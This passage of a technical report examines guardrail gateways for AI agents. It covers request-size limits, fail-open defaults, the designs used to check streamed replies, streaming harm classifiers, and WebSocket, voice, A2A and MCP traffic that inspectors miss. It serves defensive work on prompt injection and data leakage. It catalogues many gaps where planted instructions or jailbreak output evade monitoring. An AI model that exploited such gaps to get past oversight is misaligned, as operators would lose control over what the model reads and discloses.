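Under these rules, an operator who has only a Deny rule may lose some coverage by upgrading to 1.4.0. The old version searched the first part of an oversized body and refused the request if it found the value there. In the new version, the same rule fails to evaluate on an oversized body, so it refuses nothing. Rewriting it as a Require rule closes this gap. If large requests have to get through, a Deny rule on `request.bodyPrefix` restores the old check, and the field's name shows readers that the check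 is partial.

### A larger buffer, and what remains above it

Version 1.6 of agentgateway's standalone edition raised the default buffer for model requests from 2 MiB to 32 MiB to make room for long prompts, according to agentgateway, so fewer requests exceed the limit. The gateway now refuses any MCP request body above the limit with status code 413, the standard web response for content that is too large. An MCP request that is too large to read therefore no longer gets past a Deny rule. Envoy Gateway's *Request Buffering*, the documentation for another open-source gateway, describes the same response for bodies above a limit that the operator sets.

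A model request may still be subject to the smaller limit. According to agentgateway's *Buffering*, the 32 MiB limit applies only after the gateway has chosen a model as the destination. A policy that runs before that choice has a 2 MiB limit, even if the request later goes to a model. Setting `maxBufferSize` replaces both defaults. The page's sample configuration sets it to 2,097,152 bytes (2 MiB), so an operator who copies the sample unchanged reduces the limit for model requests to a sixteenth of the default.

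Some permitted files exceed even 32 MiB. The Gemini API accepts PDFs of up to 50 MB inside a request, according to Google's guide. A PDF at that limit exceeds agentgateway's default even before base64 encoding makes it a third larger. It is also more than twelve times the size that Model Armor, Google's guardrail service, will scan, so Model Armor skips some PDFs that the Gemini API accepts.

A larger buffer also takes more memory. The limit applies to each request, so a gateway buffering 100 requests at once could need up to 200 MiB under the old default and about 3.1 GiB under the new one. agentgateway suggests keeping the general limit low and raising it only on routes that carry large bodies. Its example of a protective limit for a gateway that faces untrusted clients is 32 KiB, which would be too small for many agent requests with an attachment.

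agentgateway's documentation is not entirely consistent about model requests above the limit. The buffering page warns that a request fails if a policy needs the complete body and the body does not fit, and it names authorization based on the body as a common case. This is true of a Require rule, but Guan and the authorization page both say that a failed Deny rule lets the request continue. The statements may apply to different processing stages or versions. An operator who relies on Deny rules can check how the installed version behaves by sending a harmless oversized request through it.

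Another way to handle a long prompt or response is to split it into chunks and evaluate each one separately, as Cloudflare's guardrails do. This covers the whole text but takes longer than checking only the first part. Cloudflare estimates that an evaluation usually adds about 500 milliseconds, and more for large requests. A planted instruction that spans two chunks may also be harder to recognise unless the chunks overlap. Splitting helps when a detector can take only a limited amount of text, but the gateway still needs access to the full body to split it.

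### Refusing what the inspector cannot read

When a guardrail cannot read something, products differ in whether they refuse it or let it through by default. agentgateway's *Body buffering* describes a policy that holds a body until it is complete. The policy refuses bodies over the size limit by default, but an operator can choose `failOpen` to let them through. Model Armor skips files that are too large and leaves the decision to the calling program. LiteLLM's Model Armor integration lets images through.

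Refusal, the default that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended, is more secure because an outsider can plant instructions in any format that nobody checks. It also helps the operator learn that the guardrail cannot read scans, because an employee whose scan the gateway rejects will complain, whereas nobody has a reason to ask about a scan that goes through.

But much of a purchasing department's work involves PDF invoices, scanned letters and photographs of delivery notes. If the guardrail reads only text, a strict rule against unread content would stop the invoice job on its first request. Employees under pressure might then turn to a personal account or an unenrolled assistant, whose traffic would bypass the gateway. The company would lose the check on the text as well, while the gateway's log would show fewer unread files.

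The amount of work that refusing unread content would disrupt varies too much between companies for a general estimate. Before refusing anything, an operator can count the unread parts in a few weeks of traffic, by format and size. If most are photographs slightly over 4 MB, or WebP images that the service cannot open, the gateway can shrink or convert them. It must then forward the converted copy to the model, so that the model receives the same file the inspector read. Refusing formats that nobody uses disrupts no work. The remaining cases, such as long contracts and recordings, are harder.

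How to handle an unread file should depend on what the guardrail is meant to prevent. A planted instruction does harm when the agent acts on it, so an operator could admit an unread scan and then require human approval before the agent sends an email or changes a payment in the same run. The approver needs to know which file in the conversation no guardrail has read. Approval at that stage cannot protect confidential data in an outgoing file, because the provider receives the file with the request. To keep such data inside the company, the gateway has to refuse to forward unread files, even though this will stop some harmless ones.

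A refusal must also be specific enough for the program to handle correctly. If an agent receives only status code 413, it may send the same request again, or drop the attachment and answer without it. In the invoice job, it could then compare the invoice with the supplier's written record without reading the bank letter, and tell the employee that everything agrees. An error message that names the rejected file lets the developer stop the run or have the agent tell the employee which document it could not use.

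## Can a streamed reply be checked before the user or the agent acts on it?

The inspectors described so far receive a complete message, even if they read only part of it. A streamed reply starts reaching the user before the model has finished writing it. A guardrail can wait for the whole text, but then the user has to wait too. If it checks the text as it arrives, it has to judge the reply without its ending, and by the time it flags a problem, the user may already have read the offending part or the agent may have acted on it.

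### A card number in two chunks

Model providers usually stream replies as *server-sent events*, a web format in which the server keeps one response open and writes a series of short text events into it. Each event has a line of data and often a name. For a model's reply, the data is a small piece of JSON holding the next chunk of the reply, which may be a single token or several words. The receiving program can display each chunk as it arrives.

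Streaming lets the user start reading sooner, but the full reply takes about as long to finish. NVIDIA's *Stream Smarter and Safer*, an undated post about its NeMo Guardrails toolkit, distinguishes the time to the first token, which streaming cuts, from the time between tokens, which stays about the same. A model that writes 50 tokens per second needs 20 seconds for a 1,000-token reply either way, but with streaming the user can read during that time.

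Suppose a guardrail uses a text pattern to find card numbers, defined as 16 digits in groups of four. A reply could reach it as follows (simplified, with a standard test number):

```
event: content_block_delta
data: {"delta": {"text": "The card on file is 4111 1111 "}}

event: content_block_delta
data: {"delta": {"text": "1111 1111, valid until May."}}
```

If a 16-digit card number is split evenly across two chunks, a guardrail that checks each chunk alone misses it because neither half matches the pattern. It would find the whole number if it joined the second chunk to the first before checking. Shortening the pattern to eight digits would make it flag dates and order numbers. Stricter checks depend even more on having every digit. For example, agentgateway 1.6 added the Luhn checksum to its built-in card pattern. The checksum uses all the digits to rule out most numbers that only look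 like card numbers.

Joining the chunks makes the number detectable, but if the gateway has already forwarded the first chunk, the user has half the number. The gateway also needs a rule for when to forward each chunk.

### Four designs

In *full buffering*, the gateway collects chunks until the model has finished, checks the complete reply, and then forwards or blocks it. Nothing gets out unchecked, but the user can't read the reply as it is generated.

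In *windowed release*, the gateway collects a set amount of text, called a window, and checks it, usually together with some of the text before it. If the window passes, the gateway forwards the new text and starts on the next window, so the user receives the reply in bursts. If the window fails, the gateway ends the reply.

In *parallel checking*, the gateway forwards each chunk immediately and keeps a copy. Each time the copy grows by a set amount, the guardrail checks it while the stream continues. If the guardrail flags the copy, the gateway cuts off the stream.

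In a *final check*, the guardrail reads the complete text only after the gateway has forwarded the last chunk, so it can report its result but can't block the reply.

The table compares the four for a 1,000-token reply streamed at 50 tokens per second, with 200-token windows and half a second per check. Half a second is roughly the delay Cloudflare estimates for its guardrails.

| Design | First words reach the user after | Offending text that can get out before a block | Text the detector reads |
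|---|---|---|---|
| Full buffering | 20.5 seconds | None | Whole reply |
| Windowed release | 4.5 seconds | The start of a passage that crosses a window boundary | One window |
| Parallel checking | Almost no delay | About 225 tokens: a full window, and what the model writes during the check | One window, or the text so far |
| Final check | Almost no delay | The whole reply | Whole reply |

Full buffering and a final check give the detector the same text, so they should produce the same verdict, only at different times. The other two designs give the detector less context, so they can also produce a different verdict.

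Streaming mainly benefits people who read along, so full buffering does little harm when nobody is watching the reply. The last token arrives after 20 seconds in any case, and the check makes an overnight invoice script wait only half a second longer before it can use the reply.

### What the products do

The next table shows which of these designs current products use. It is based on AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration*, OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking*, and the streaming documentation for Portkey, Cloudflare and Cisco's guardrail proxy, DefenseClaw. Portkey last modified its page on 24 July 2026. The other pages are undated.

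| Product and mode | Design | If the guardrail objects |
|---|---|---|
| Bedrock Guardrails, synchronous (default) | Windowed release | The user does not receive the text |
| Bedrock Guardrails, asynchronous | Parallel checking | Bedrock blocks the chunks that follow |
| NeMo Guardrails, `stream_first: True` (default) | Parallel checking | The stream ends with an error |
| NeMo Guardrails, `stream_first: False` | Windowed release | The stream ends with an error, before the user receives the window's new text |
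| DefenseClaw, action mode | Windowed release for the first 1,024 bytes, then parallel checking, then a final check | In mid-stream, DefenseClaw sends a block message and ends the stream |
| OpenAI Guardrails, `stream=True` | Parallel checking | The text may already have appeared briefly |
| Portkey | Final check | The program receives the verdict and decides |
| Cloudflare, gateway endpoints | Full buffering | Cloudflare can still withhold the reply |
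| Cloudflare, REST API | Final check | Cloudflare logs the verdict |

In Amazon Bedrock, a developer turns on asynchronous mode by adding one parameter, `streamProcessingMode`, to the model request. The program that sends the request can therefore change how the replies it receives are checked. Asynchronous mode doesn't support masking, because a guardrail can't replace an account number in text that the user already has. AWS warns about this but doesn't say whether Bedrock refuses a policy that calls for masking or sends the data unmasked, so an operator who relies on masking should test it. In synchronous mode, Bedrock scans every chunk before sending it, so it can catch a problem before the user sees the text. AWS calls this mode more accurate for that reason, but accuracy depends on how much text each scan covers, and AWS doesn't give that figure.

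**NeMo Guardrails** requires developers to enable streaming for output checks. If they request a stream without doing so, NeMo returns an error that identifies the missing setting, which is safer than streaming with the checks silently off. Once streaming is enabled, NeMo by default sends each portion to the user before checking it, and each check covers 200 new tokens plus 50 tokens of context. NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming*, in the version 0.21.0 documentation, lists the same defaults.

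NVIDIA's post and its configuration guide differ on what the user gains from `stream_first`. In the post, NeMo sends tokens to the user as the model generates them. In the guide, NeMo fills a buffer of 200 tokens and then releases it, either before or after the check. If the guide is right, the default setting saves only the time the check takes, and the user still waits for 200 tokens. An operator can find out which description is correct by timing how long the first words of a long reply take to appear.

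DefenseClaw holds and scans the first 1,024 bytes of a reply, then scans again each time the reply has grown by at least 500 characters. Each scan covers the accumulated text, so a pattern can still match a card number split between chunks. These scans use only patterns, because Cisco considers a language model too slow to run on every chunk. The full inspection, which can include a language model, runs when the reply is complete. A reply that reveals confidential plans in ordinary words could therefore reach the user before any check that could recognise it. This applies even to replies shorter than 1,024 bytes, since DefenseClaw also releases those after a pattern scan. In observe mode, DefenseClaw forwards the chunks without scanning them mid-stream and relies on a log entry at the end.

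Cisco's page also corrects several claims about settings that the program does not have. One is `guardrail.streaming.min_chunk_bytes`, which supposedly defaults to 64. The real setting is `guardrail.stream_buffer_bytes`, which defaults to 1,024. Using the wrong name in a configuration file would have had no effect.

**Portkey** never blocks a streamed reply. It sends the guardrail's verdict in an extra chunk after the marker that normally ends the stream, and only if the request sets the header `x-portkey-strict-open-ai-compliance` to false. By default the header is true, so the guardrail runs but the program never receives the verdict. Even with the header set to false, a program that stops reading at the end marker would miss it. Portkey says developers who use Anthropic's own library for the Messages endpoint can't read the verdict and have to send plain web requests instead.

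Cloudflare's guardrail handles streamed replies differently depending on where the program sends the request. On the gateway endpoints, Cloudflare turns a streamed request into an ordinary one and returns the whole reply at once. On the REST API, the user receives the full stream regardless of the guardrail's verdict. In both cases, Cloudflare checks the prompt and enforces its rules on it. A developer who moves an application from the gateway endpoints to the REST API may be glad to have streaming back and not notice that the output guardrail no longer blocks anything. Full support for streaming is on Cloudflare's roadmap.

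### What an overlap between windows guarantees

Windowed checks usually repeat some earlier text so that window boundaries do not split a passage. If each window begins with the last *k* tokens of the previous window, any passage of up to *k* + 1 tokens appears whole in at least one window.

To prove this, take the window in which the passage's last token first appears. If that is the first window, it starts at the beginning of the reply and so contains the whole passage. Otherwise, the previous window ended before that token. The rest of the passage is at most *k* tokens long and comes directly before the last token, so any part of it in the previous window must be among that window's final *k* tokens, which the new window repeats.

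In NeMo's documentation, the guardrail first reads a window of tokens 1 to 200, then one of tokens 151 to 400. By the same rule, the third window would be tokens 351 to 600. Consecutive windows overlap by 50 tokens, so every passage of up to 51 tokens appears whole in some window. A longer passage may not. For example, no window contains all of a 52-token passage at tokens 150 to 201, because the first window ends at token 200 and the second starts at token 151.

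At about four characters per token, 51 tokens are roughly 200 characters, which is enough for a card number or an email address but not for a long paragraph from a contract. A passage of 100 tokens is split for 49 of every 200 possible starting positions, or about a quarter of the time. A detector may still recognise a split passage from most of its text.

The guarantee also covers only what the guardrail reads. Suppose `stream_first` is false and a card number spans tokens 195 to 206. The first window contains half the number and passes, so NeMo releases everything through token 200. The second window contains the whole number, and NeMo blocks tokens 201 to 400, but the user already has the first half. With the default setting, the user receives the whole number before NeMo runs the check that finds it.

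A gateway could hold back the last 50 tokens of each window until the next window passes, so that no part of a passage of up to 51 tokens is released before the guardrail has read all of it. The first words would arrive no later, but the 50 tokens held back would arrive one window later, or about four seconds at 50 tokens per second. According to its documentation, NeMo releases all the new tokens as soon as a window passes.

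NVIDIA's guide gives three sample settings, which can be compared by assuming the same speed for each. The waiting times assume that NeMo fills its buffer before releasing anything, and they exclude the time the check takes.

| Sample setting | New tokens per window | Overlap | Wait for the first words | Longest passage certain to appear whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low latency | 50 | 20 | 1 second | 21 tokens |
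| Default | 200 | 50 | 4 seconds | 51 tokens |
| Safety first | 300 | 75 | 6 seconds | 76 tokens |

In these samples, a longer guarantee comes with a longer wait, but the wait depends on the number of new tokens, while the guarantee depends on the overlap. A window of 100 new tokens with an overlap of 50 would halve the default wait and keep the guarantee of 51 tokens, but would require ten checks per 1,000 tokens instead of five. Smaller windows also give the detector less context, which matters more for judging meaning than for finding a number. NVIDIA's post recommends 200 to 256 tokens for checks that need context, such as those for invented facts, and warns that windows of 128 may miss violations that span several chunks.

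The defaults also depend on how a developer uses the toolkit. NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.rails.llm.buffer*, the reference page for the code that cuts the windows, lists defaults of 10 new tokens and 5 tokens of context for the underlying class. The configuration file overrides these. If a developer creates the class directly without setting the values, only strings of up to six tokens are guaranteed to fall within a single window, and a card number may be longer than that.

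Checking all the accumulated text each time, as DefenseClaw does, avoids boundaries because each check starts from the beginning of the reply. But the detector has to process more text: 11,000 tokens in total for a 2,000-token reply checked every 200 tokens, compared with 2,450 for NeMo's windows. The difference hardly matters when the detector is a text pattern, but it can multiply the cost of the guardrail when the detector is a language model.

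### Tool calls that arrive in fragments

A streamed tool call is easier to check than streamed text because the agent can't run the tool until every fragment of the call's arguments has arrived.

LangWatch's *Streaming*, the documentation for another model gateway, shows a call that reads a file. The first fragment of the arguments is `{"path":` and the second is ` "./README.md"}`. Neither is valid JSON alone, and a guardrail that checked them separately could not match a rule about which files the agent may read. A gateway can handle such a call in four steps:

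1. It forwards ordinary text under whichever design the operator has chosen.
2. When an event opens a tool call, the gateway holds that event and the fragments that follow. The model may write several calls in one reply, so the gateway uses the index in each event to keep their arguments apart.
3. When the call is complete, the gateway joins the fragments, parses the JSON and checks every argument.
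4. If the call passes, the gateway forwards the events it held, unchanged and in their original order. If not, it ends the reply with an error.

The agent loses only the time the check takes, because it has to wait for the last fragment anyway. The exception is a program that shows the arguments as they arrive, such as a coding assistant that displays a file while the model writes it. Its user would see nothing until the check finished, and then the whole file at once. The gateway also has to preserve the original fragments. LangWatch says Claude Code and Codex depend on the exact order of the streamed events, and that reformatting them breaks the assistants' parsers.

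If a reply contains two tool calls and only the second fails inspection, a gateway that releases each call separately will already have forwarded the first. The agent might then carry out half of a plan. DefenseClaw avoids this in action mode by holding all tool-call fragments until the stream has ended and the calls have passed its inspection.

Other products check tool calls less carefully than text. LangWatch's per-chunk guardrail runs only on chunks with visible text and skips tool-call fragments, so it has a content gap in the part of the reply that leads to actions. With Portkey, the agent has the complete tool call before the verdict arrives and may already have run the tool. A developer can prevent this by making the agent wait for Portkey's extra chunk before running any tool.

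A framework hook that runs before a tool call usually receives the assembled arguments, so streaming doesn't affect it. An operator who already checks every call in such a hook can choose how to check streamed text mainly with human readers in mind.

### When the guard fails in mid-stream

A guardrail that relies on an outside service can lose contact with it halfway through a reply. The gateway must then let the rest through unchecked (fail open) or block it (fail closed), when part of the text is already on the user's screen. It also can't quietly restart the reply with another model. LangWatch switches providers only before sending the first chunk, because text from two models would not fit together and the tool call identifiers would no longer match.

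In version 1.6 of its standalone edition, agentgateway began failing closed by default. If a provider guard, such as one that calls Bedrock Guardrails, fails while checking a streamed reply or a realtime connection, the gateway now rejects the content. After upgrading, operators with an unreliable guardrail service may see replies break off that would previously have continued unchecked. Frequent checks make both these breaks and false alarms more likely. Setting `failureMode: failOpen` on the guard restores the version 1.5 behaviour.

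LangWatch does the opposite and lets a chunk through if its per-chunk guardrail returns an error or takes longer than 50 milliseconds. LangWatch argues that blocking a user's stream because of a slow policy service is worse than letting an occasional chunk through. That is reasonable if delays are rare, but a guardrail that always takes longer than 50 milliseconds would let every chunk through. LangWatch records these cases on the request's trace, but not in the metric that counts fail-open verdicts for its other guardrails, so they would not appear on a dashboard built on that metric.

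When the guardrail service does not answer, Cloudflare blocks the request if the operator has set at least one category of content to block. If the operator has set categories only to flag, Cloudflare lets the request through unevaluated. This is a sensible default because an operator who only wants a log would rarely want an outage to stop work.

The program has to handle the text it has already received, whatever ended the stream. NVIDIA leaves this to the caller. In a chat window, the developer might remove the partial text and show a notice. An agent should also leave the partial text out of the stored conversation, or the next request will send the blocked text back to the model. LangWatch uses different error codes for a lost connection and a guardrail's refusal, so that the program can retry only when the connection was lost.

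### Classifiers for partial text

Most classifiers learn from complete replies, and their accuracy can fall sharply on unfinished ones. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) measured this in *From Judgment to Interference*, using models they had trained to recognise harmful replies. One model, based on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, had an F1 score of 92.8 on complete replies but only 78.6 when it judged each reply as it grew. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of harmful replies found, and these figures average the scores for harmful and harmless replies.

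False alarms caused most of the decline. The model still found 98% of the harmful replies, but it wrongly flagged about 37% of the harmless ones, compared with 7% when it read them in full. A classifier that judges a reply after every token has many chances to raise a false alarm, and a single false alarm is enough to end the reply.

Li and colleagues then trained a monitor on 29,000 exchanges in which they had labelled individual words as harmful or harmless. At the same size, it scored 97.5 on growing replies and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless ones. On average, it detected a harmful reply after 18% of its tokens. An operator can require several harmful tokens before the monitor stops a reply. Raising this number from one to ten increased the share of correct alarms from about 84% to 98% but reduced the share of harmful replies found from 99% to 91%.

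These figures may not apply to an agent misled by a planted instruction, because the user's prompt is then harmless and the harm enters through a tool result. Only 160 of the 12,837 harmful replies in the dataset, about 1.2%, followed a harmless prompt. The monitor reads the prompt as well as the reply, so harmful prompts may partly explain how quickly it detects harmful replies.

Later work tries to compensate for the fact that streaming guardrails must judge a reply before seeing how it ends. According to *FreoStream* (2026), this leads them to block harmless text on sensitive subjects and makes them less reliable against *jailbreaks*, prompts written to make a model produce what it should refuse. In *Predict, Don't React* (2026), Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues trained a guardrail called StreamGuard to forecast harm from a partial reply. For each partial reply, they had four models write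 four continuations each, used another guardrail to score how harmful the 16 results were, and trained StreamGuard to predict the average score.

They compared it with Qwen3Guard-Stream, a classifier introduced in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) that labels every token safe, unsafe or controversial. The test used 813 harmful replies in which annotators had marked the sentence where the harm begins. An intervention counted as on time if it came before the end of that sentence.

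| Guardrail (8 billion parameters) | On time | Late | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| StreamGuard | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, strict setting | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% |

The improvement is small. In 91% of the replies, the marked sentence is the first one, so the test provides little evidence about replies that begin harmlessly and turn harmful later. Reading the complete text still has an advantage. Across six other benchmarks, the Qwen3Guard version that reads finished replies averaged an F1 score of 83.6, compared with 81.9 for StreamGuard.

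*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks whole sentences instead of tokens. Its gateway holds each sentence until the guardrail approves it, while the model writes the next one. On five benchmarks, SentGuard found an average of 90.5% of harmful replies within two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.41% of harmless ones at some point. Wrongly stopping about one in 13 harmless replies would annoy most users, but the rate may well be lower on ordinary business text because benchmarks of this kind deliberately include sensitive material.

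Checking replies in pieces added little delay in simulated replays by Yu and colleagues. Each reply had 160 tokens, split into 16 pieces, and each check took 36 milliseconds. The checks added 576 milliseconds in total when the model had to pause for each one. When the model kept writing during the checks, they added 36 milliseconds at speeds of up to 160 tokens per second, and 102.5 milliseconds at 320. At 50 tokens per second, a first piece of ten tokens would reach the user after about a quarter of a second, compared with four seconds for NeMo's default window. The replays did not include network delays, and an outside guardrail service would take longer.

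Checking a reply less often takes less computation. The classifier in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) scores the reply at only a few checkpoints. The paper distinguishes harmful prompts from harmful outcomes, because a model may refuse the request. Training is another obstacle, since someone has to label individual tokens. *NExT-Guard* (2026) avoids this labeling by tracking signals that already exist inside a model.

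*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a study of guardrails against jailbreaks, provides the most direct evidence on how often a streamed reply is stopped too late. The researchers took the attacks that only the output classifier had blocked, cut each reply at the token where the classifier first flagged it, and checked whether the text before that point already contained harmful information. The system had stopped the stream too late in 1.17% of jailbreak attempts. The attempts counted appear to include those that the input classifier blocked before the model wrote anything, so the share would be higher among replies that had started to stream.

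These tests all cover harmful content, such as violence or dangerous instructions. They don't measure how early a classifier recognises a customer's bank details or a confidential plan, which a single sentence may fully disclose.

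## Which other protocols carry agent traffic that a web-request inspector cannot read?

An inspector for ordinary web traffic is built to read one request and one response, each with a text body. Server-sent events, covered in the previous section, split the response into pieces, but every piece still answers a single request. Agents also use channels where either side can send a message at any time, where the answer comes back on another connection, or where the body is audio or binary data.

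### Socket connections to model providers

A *WebSocket* starts with a web request to keep the connection open. The client and server can then send each other messages, called frames, at any time without further web requests. An inspector that reads only web requests therefore reads only the opening one, which normally contains a key and an address but no prompt.

Text agents now use WebSocket connections for speed. OpenAI's undated guide to its WebSocket mode, which uses GPT-6.2 Astra in its examples, reports that runs with 20 or more tool calls finished up to about 40% faster. According to InfoQ (2026), Cline and Cursor, which make coding assistants, measured speed gains of 39% and up to 30%, respectively. xAI's *WebSocket Mode* describes the same arrangement for xAI's models.

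The saving comes partly from the agent sending only the new items and the previous response's identifier on each turn, while the provider keeps the rest in memory. A model gateway can therefore inspect a tool result only once, whereas in the invoice example it could do so again with every later request. If the guardrail times out on the frame that carries the result and fails open, no later request resends the text. OpenAI's ordinary web requests can use the same identifiers, so they can also omit text that was sent earlier.

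One connection can carry up to 32 named conversations, with 16 responses in progress at once and their events interleaved. An inspector has to sort the events by `stream_id` before joining any chunks, or it may combine parts of different replies. A developer can also branch a conversation into a new stream that inherits its context. If a rule forbids outside email after the agent has read a confidential record, the inspector has to carry that history over to the new stream.

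Gateways treat these frames differently:

- Bifrost's *Responses API over WebSocket*, which is undated, describes running the events through the same hooks before and after the model call as ordinary requests.
- LiteLLM's undated feature table lists WebSocket mode as supported for all providers, but limits guardrails to text that is not streamed. Replies on a socket arrive as a stream of events, so an operator should assume that the guardrails miss them until a test shows otherwise.
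- Vercel's *OpenAI Responses API WebSocket Mode with AI Gateway*, updated on 8 September 2026, sets limits on frame size and duration but describes no check on content. Vercel closes each connection after about 13 minutes. This is useful where a gateway checks permissions only at the opening, because a withdrawn permission could otherwise stay in effect for as long as the connection lasts.

A WebSocket may also cover only part of the route from the agent to the provider. Cloudflare's *WebSockets API* offers WebSockets even for providers that don't support them, so a network proxy between the agent and Cloudflare may have to parse frames that the provider never receives.

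### Realtime voice sessions

In a voice session over a WebSocket, the audio travels as encoded data inside JSON events. A text guardrail can't interpret the audio, so it can read at most a transcript. With *WebRTC*, the browser technology for live calls, the audio doesn't pass through the gateway.

The table draws on five undated pages: LiteLLM's *Realtime API Guardrails* and *Realtime voice over WebRTC*, agentgateway's *OpenAI Realtime*, TrueFoundry's WebRTC guide, and *Realtime API* from the AISIX gateway's documentation. The AISIX page covers version 1.11.0.

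| Gateway | Connection | What guardrails read |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | WebSocket | The transcript of each spoken turn, before the model answers |
| AISIX | WebSocket | Text events in both directions |
| agentgateway on Kubernetes | WebSocket | Nothing; the gateway only counts tokens |
| LiteLLM | WebRTC | Nothing; the gateway only measures usage |
| TrueFoundry | WebRTC | Nothing; live media bypasses the gateway |

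agentgateway can't even count tokens if the two sides compress their frames, so its guide has the operator remove the header that negotiates compression. Its standalone edition may do more, since the notes for version 1.6 mention provider guards on realtime connections.

LiteLLM's voice guardrail stops the model from replying until the transcript has been checked. LiteLLM turns off automatic replies for the session and forwards the audio unchanged to OpenAI, which transcribes it with a separate speech model. If the transcript passes, LiteLLM requests a reply. Otherwise, it has the model speak a warning. This can stop a spoken instruction from taking effect, but it can't keep confidential speech from OpenAI, which has the recording before the guardrail has the text. The speech model may also mishear a word that the voice model understands, the same mismatch that arises when a file is converted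 twice. LiteLLM says the model never processes a blocked instruction, but it lists no step that deletes the blocked turn from the session. A later answer may therefore still draw on that turn, and operators can test for this.

Only LiteLLM's own content filter supports this mode. If an operator assigns this mode to another vendor's guardrail, the gateway logs an error and starts without that guardrail, so voice sessions run unprotected.

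Operators also need to know which providers are covered when a gateway claims to inspect voice. AISIX doesn't serve Google's Gemini Live or Amazon Bedrock on this endpoint because they use different event protocols. According to TrueFoundry, Bedrock's voice model, Nova Sonic, doesn't use a WebSocket. Where a gateway can't carry a voice protocol, developers connect directly to the provider. LLM Gateway's product announcement, *Realtime Voice API*, says voice was the one thing customers still had to route around that gateway.

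WebRTC traffic also bypasses the gateway by design. The gateway issues a short-lived key, which the browser uses to exchange audio directly with the provider. Transcripts, session commands and messages about delegated work travel on a separate data channel of the same connection. OpenAI recommends WebRTC over WebSockets for browsers and mobile apps because it performs more consistently, so developers who follow this advice send traffic that the gateway does not inspect.

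An operator can recover some of this. Microsoft's documentation describes an observer socket that listens to or records a WebRTC session. LiteLLM already joins each call over its own connection, and by default it won't start a call it can't join, but it uses the connection only for billing. A guardrail could probably read transcripts the same way, though only after someone had spoken the words.

### Messages between agents

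Agents from different companies can also delegate work to each other. The best-known standard is Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google announced in April 2025 and gave to the Linux Foundation two months later, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Each agent publishes an *Agent Card* listing its skills and address. Another agent can then send it a task, which moves through states such as submitted, working and completed.

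Suppose the purchasing agent asks a freight company's agent for a delivery date. The freight company's agent may at first reply only that the task is under way. An hour later, the company's server can send the date as a push notification to an address that the purchasing agent supplied. An inspector on outgoing requests would read the question and the acknowledgement, but not the delivery date.

The body may not be readable text either. *AgentRFC* (2026) lists three forms that A2A messages can take, two based on JSON and one on gRPC, a system that normally packs messages into a binary format. An inspector can't reliably interpret that format without the field definitions. A gateway that checks only A2A's JSON forms therefore has a content gap for agents that use gRPC.

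Even reading every message reveals little about what the other agent does. *A2ABreak* (2026), a security analysis of version 1.0.0 of the specification, points out that remote agents hide their internal state by design, so the client can't verify what happens to the data it sends them. The paper contrasts them with MCP servers, which it describes as fully under the host's control. That description fits a server on the company's own machine but overstates the host's control over one that another company runs.

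Checking each protocol separately can also miss data that moves between them. The agent might read a supplier's payment terms through MCP, as it is permitted to do, and then include them in its A2A message to the freight company. The A2A inspector can read the terms but has no information about where they came from. *Public-Sharing Labels and Verbatim Field Egress in an MCP-to-A2A Agent Configuration* (2026) studies this kind of flow and cites an Internet-Draft that warns against considering each protocol in isolation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* proposes that the limits on a delegated task should also apply to any tool call the second agent makes for it. A shared gateway could enforce those limits within one company, but a client that delegates to another company has to trust that company to apply them.

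### MCP messages other than tool calls

An MCP server can offer *resources*, which are files or records for the agent to read, and *prompts*, which are reusable templates. Each has its own methods, so a guardrail that runs only on `tools/call` inspects neither. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says an agent can freely read resources but needs approval for tools, because only tools have side effects. This rule is reasonable for preventing damage by the server, but it doesn't protect against instructions planted in a resource, which the model reads just as it reads a tool result.

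A vendor may say its product covers these messages even when the product offers little control over them. Aklivity, which makes a gateway called Zilla, says in an undated guide that its guardrails cover tool calls, resources and prompts. But the settings described in the guide apply to tool arguments and outputs. They check whether data has the right type or structure, so a planted instruction can pass as a valid string.

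Some requests go from the server to the client. With *sampling*, the server requests text from the client's model. With *elicitation*, it requests information from the user, such as a confirmation or a missing value. In the November 2025 revision, the server sent these requests over an open stream, and the client returned its answer separately. An inspector that expects every request to come from the client may mistake the server's request for an ordinary reply and the client's answer for a message with no matching request. Both messages matter because the server's text goes to the model or the user, and the answer leaves the company. A gateway in front of several servers also has to match each answer to the server that requested it, and the notes for agentgateway 1.5 list this routing as an improvement.

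Gateways may also translate MCP calls into requests for an older web service, so the service receives a different message from the one the client sent. Guan describes research that found a flaw in how Higress, agentgateway, LiteLLM and Unla do this, which let tool arguments change parts of the web request outside their own fields. Version 0.12.0 of agentgateway encodes the values so that they stay in their fields, and accepts only headers declared in the service's definition.

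### How the MCP revision of 28 July 2026 changes inspection

The July revision brings MCP much closer to the pattern of one request and one response. Vaswani (2026) explains in *Migrate Sessions to Stateless Requests with MCP 2026-07-28* that the previous revision required an opening handshake between client and server, while a session identifier was optional. An inspector had to store what the handshake established. Now each request carries its own version and client details, so an inspector that has just restarted can interpret it without earlier traffic.

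The table follows Model Context Protocol's changelog and the Model Context Protocol announcement.

| What the inspector needs | Revision of November 2025 | Revision of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol version and client's capabilities | In the opening handshake | In every request |
| Link between related calls | Session identifier, if the server issues one | Any handle that the server has the client pass as a tool argument |
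| Method and tool name | In the body | In the body and in required headers |
| Server's request for input | A separate request on an open stream | Inside a result marked `input_required` |
| Client's answer | A separate message | `inputResponses`, in a retry of the original call |
| Result of a long job | `tasks/result`, an experimental method | `tasks/get`, in an extension |

Several of these changes move content to places an older inspector might not read. A guardrail that reads only the finished tool result would miss the server's questions, and one that reads only a call's arguments would miss the answers. The retry adds new content to a call the guardrail has already approved, so it needs another check. A server that supports the extension for long jobs can also answer a tool call with a task handle the client didn't ask for. The result then arrives in response to `tasks/get`, which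 a guardrail limited to `tools/call` would miss.

An MCP client supplies its own name, so a gateway can log the name but shouldn't treat it as proof of identity. Servers reject requests whose headers and body don't match, according to *The 2026-07-28 MCP Specification*, an unofficial summary. A gateway that authorises calls on headers alone therefore depends on the server to check that they match the body.

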